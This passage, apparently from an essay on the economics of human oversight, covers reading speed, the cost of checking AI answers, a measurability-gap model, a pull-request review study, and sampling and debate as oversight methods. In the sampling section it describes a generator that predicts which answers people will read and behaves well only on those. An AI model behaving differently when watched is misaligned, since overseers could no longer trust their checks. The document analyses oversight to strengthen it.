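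The rate may also depend on the kind of task. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* argues that the rate rises with task difficulty. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at only 3 to 4 bits per second.

A more serious problem here is that the measure counts only choices that show up in behaviour. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist, though its size is still an open question. A reviewer who approves a report after an hour's thought has produced one bit, or about 0.0003 bits per second, but may have considered and dismissed dozens of possible faults.

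Ten bits per second roughly summarizes how fast people act on information. Nobody has derived it from anything more basic, so it is not a lower bound like Landauer's. At that rate a person could give ten accept-or-reject verdicts per second, but people are slower because they have to read and think before each one.

### Reading the standard answer

Reading speed is much better documented. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. *Does reading speed matter?* reports that most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, and that the fastest reading with comprehension confirmed in a laboratory was no more than 800. The experiment behind the 800 figure showed words one after another in the same place, so readers did not have to move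 their eyes.

A reading speed of 238 words per minute is about 20 bits per second at one bit per character. Zheng and Meister's figure for reading is higher because they calculated it from how long the eye rests on each spot and how many letters it takes in each time. Their figure implies at least 336 words per minute, which is faster than most adults read.

At the average speed, the standard answer of 750 words takes 3.2 minutes to read. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the H100 servers described earlier use about 3.7 joules per token, so the two sides compare like this:

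| | Generating the answer | Reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3.7 kilojoules | 3.8 kilojoules |
| Cost | About 0.01 cents of electricity | About $2.60 of a person's time at $50 an hour |

For the shorter median answer of 300 tokens, the server and the reader's brain each use about 1.1 kilojoules. The match is a coincidence, and the brain would have used most of that energy anyway. At 10 bits per second, the brain uses 2 joules per bit, about 7 × 10²⁰ times the Landauer bound, so it is roughly as far from the physical minimum as the servers are.

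The costs differ by a factor of about 25,000. Including hardware, at ten times the cost of the electricity, reduces that factor to a little over 2,000.

Checking also involves more than reading. Someone can read a whole proof without noticing that a step is wrong. To check a medical answer, they may have to look up a dose, and to check a program, they may have to run it. If checking takes ten times as long as reading, the standard answer takes half an hour to check and costs about $26.

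AI systems produce too much text for people to read all of it. One person reads about 317 tokens per minute. Google's programming interface alone handles nearly 32 billion tokens per minute, so reading them all would take about 100 million people working day and night, or 420 million working 40 hours a week. Much of that traffic is input to the models, but reading even a tenth of it would occupy 10 million people around the clock.

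### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini and colleagues turn this difference into a model of the economy. For each task i, they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of verifying the result. The cost to automate is

c_A = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP)),

where H_i measures how complicated the task is, K_C is the amount of compute, and A and K_IP are public and private knowledge. Doubling the compute halves this cost. The cost to verify is

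c_H = w × t / S,

where w is the verifier's wage, S is their experience, and t is how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out. That could be milliseconds for an error in a program that won't compile, or years for an investment.

Experience makes a verifier faster but also raises their hourly wage. Suppose a novice with S = 1 earns $50 an hour and a task takes one hour to show its result, so verifying it costs $50. An expert with S = 4 who earns $150 an hour can verify it in 15 minutes, for $37.50. If demand for experts pushes their wage up to $250 an hour, the expert's check costs $62.50, which is more than the novice's.

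Firms automate a task when c_A is below the wage, and people can afford to verify it when c_H is below a budget B. Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks that meets the first condition m_A and the share that meets the second m_H. They call the difference, m_A − m_H, the measurability gap and expect it to widen because compute keeps growing while human time does not.

The gap can understate the share of tasks that agents can profitably do but people can't afford to verify. If agents can profitably do 70% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points. But some of the tasks people can afford to verify may not be ones agents can profitably do, so the share could be anywhere from 20% to 50% of all tasks. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the runaway risk zone, and argue that competition will push firms to deploy agents on them anyway.

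They also warn against using AI to close the gap, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the generator and give false confidence. Murray explains in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that two systems that share assumptions can reinforce the same errors.

### Does the human cost have to stay high?

The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that verification cannot get much cheaper. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) states this assumption strongly, describing the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology".

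That is roughly true of reading speed. Even at 800 words per minute, the standard answer would take almost a minute to read, so faster reading could cut the time by a factor of three or four at most. It is much less true of how much a person has to read, which software can reduce. Anyone who trusts the Lean checker can skip the Navier–Stokes proof and read only the formal statement and its definitions.

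The equation for c_H allows for such savings, since a better test can reduce t. But Catalini and colleagues count any check that becomes fully measurable, such as an automated test of a program, as execution rather than verification. The human bottleneck therefore consists, by definition, of the checks that nobody has automated yet, so it is unsurprising that human time limits them. Evidence is needed to establish how large this remainder is and how fast it shrinks, because the model doesn't determine either.

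Treating t as a cost also seems too pessimistic for some tasks. An investor who waits five years for a result can wait for a hundred other results at the same time. Catalini and colleagues reply that the investor is liable for undetected errors during the wait. This risk is real, but more hours of human attention would not necessarily reduce it.

The supply of good verifiers could also fall. Beginners learn to spot errors by doing routine work, and AI is taking over much of that work. Murray reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%, according to research cited in the paper. Catalini and colleagues suggest using AI to give beginners simulated practice instead, which might train them faster. If it works, S would rise, and the human cost could fall.

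### Evidence from practice

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company set no limit on spending for AI coding tools.

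Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose use did not change that month. Their main estimate is that the tools increased output 1.46-fold. The effect could be as large as the full 2.09-fold rise if AI also caused the growth shared by all developers.

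Review changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. These figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. The number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

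Reviewers handled the extra load mostly by approving changes without comment. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, adjusting for size, author and month.

This is good evidence that people had too little time to review everything as carefully as before. Output still doubled, because the company sent more changes through AI review. There is also no clear evidence that quality suffered. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

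He and colleagues caution that these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with many new projects and generous budgets. The results are therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't rule out a slow decline or a rare, serious failure.

It is also unclear whether the AI reviews were as good as the human ones they replaced. Researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers, as He and colleagues point out.

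### Getting more from each human judgement

If people cannot read everything, they can read a part chosen for them. The options differ in how that part is chosen and in what the person still has to judge.

#### AI assistance

An AI assistant can summarise an answer, look up its sources or point out likely errors. If it reduces 750 words to the 75 that matter most, reading takes 19 seconds instead of three minutes. The person then has to judge whether each reported error is real, which is often much easier than finding the error, for instance when the assistant quotes a source that contradicts the answer.

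Errors in the parts of an answer that the assistant leaves out are harder to catch, because the person may never see those parts. If a person and an AI checker each miss 10% of serious errors, and their misses are independent, only 1% of those errors get past both. If half of the errors each one misses are also missed by the other, the figure is at least 5%. It could be higher if the person reads less carefully because an AI has already checked the work.

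An overseer can measure how often human checkers miss errors by planting known errors and counting how many get through. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones, and people cannot plant a kind of error they haven't thought of.

#### Random samples

A person can also check a random sample of outputs without help. By the black-box bound, the size of the sample depends on the failure rate to rule out, and not on how much the AI writes. At 95% confidence, with every sampled answer free of failures and no time spent on anything but reading, the standard answer gives:

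| Failure rate to rule out | Answers to read | Reading time | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 16 hours | $790 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 158 hours | $7,900 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 79 working years | $7.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 79,000 working years | $7.9 billion |

Sampling is therefore a practical way to find out whether an AI makes ordinary mistakes too often, even for a provider with billions of users. For rare failures, having people read enough answers becomes very expensive, although the electricity to generate the 3 million answers in the third row would cost only about $300.

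The person must be able to judge each sampled answer correctly without help finding its faults. Having an AI screen the sample first saves time but reintroduces the problem of shared blind spots, which a larger sample does not fix. The sample must also be unpredictable, because a generator that could predict which answers people would read could behave well only on those.

When AI screens traffic and people review only the flagged cases, the filter must still be very selective at the largest scale. If it flagged 1% of the traffic through Google's interface, a million people would have to be reading at any moment. Flagging one token in 10,000 would reduce that to about 10,000 people, which a large company could employ.

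#### Asking for a few decisive judgements

Debate reduces human work the most, at least in theory. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the judge reads only 43 bits. At 10 bits per second, that would take a person about four seconds.

The person must be able to judge correctly even the hardest step that a dishonest debater could choose to dispute. They must also be able to tell whether the question under debate is the one they care about. The bounds on agreement are a reason to ask people about a few well-chosen objectives rather than try to settle all of their values.

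If both debaters overlook the same flaw, neither will point it out, and the judge will never look at that step. This is more likely when the debaters are two copies of the same model. Debaters trained by different developers might miss fewer of the same flaws, but they may have learned from much of the same text. A person who has read that text could also share some of its mistakes.
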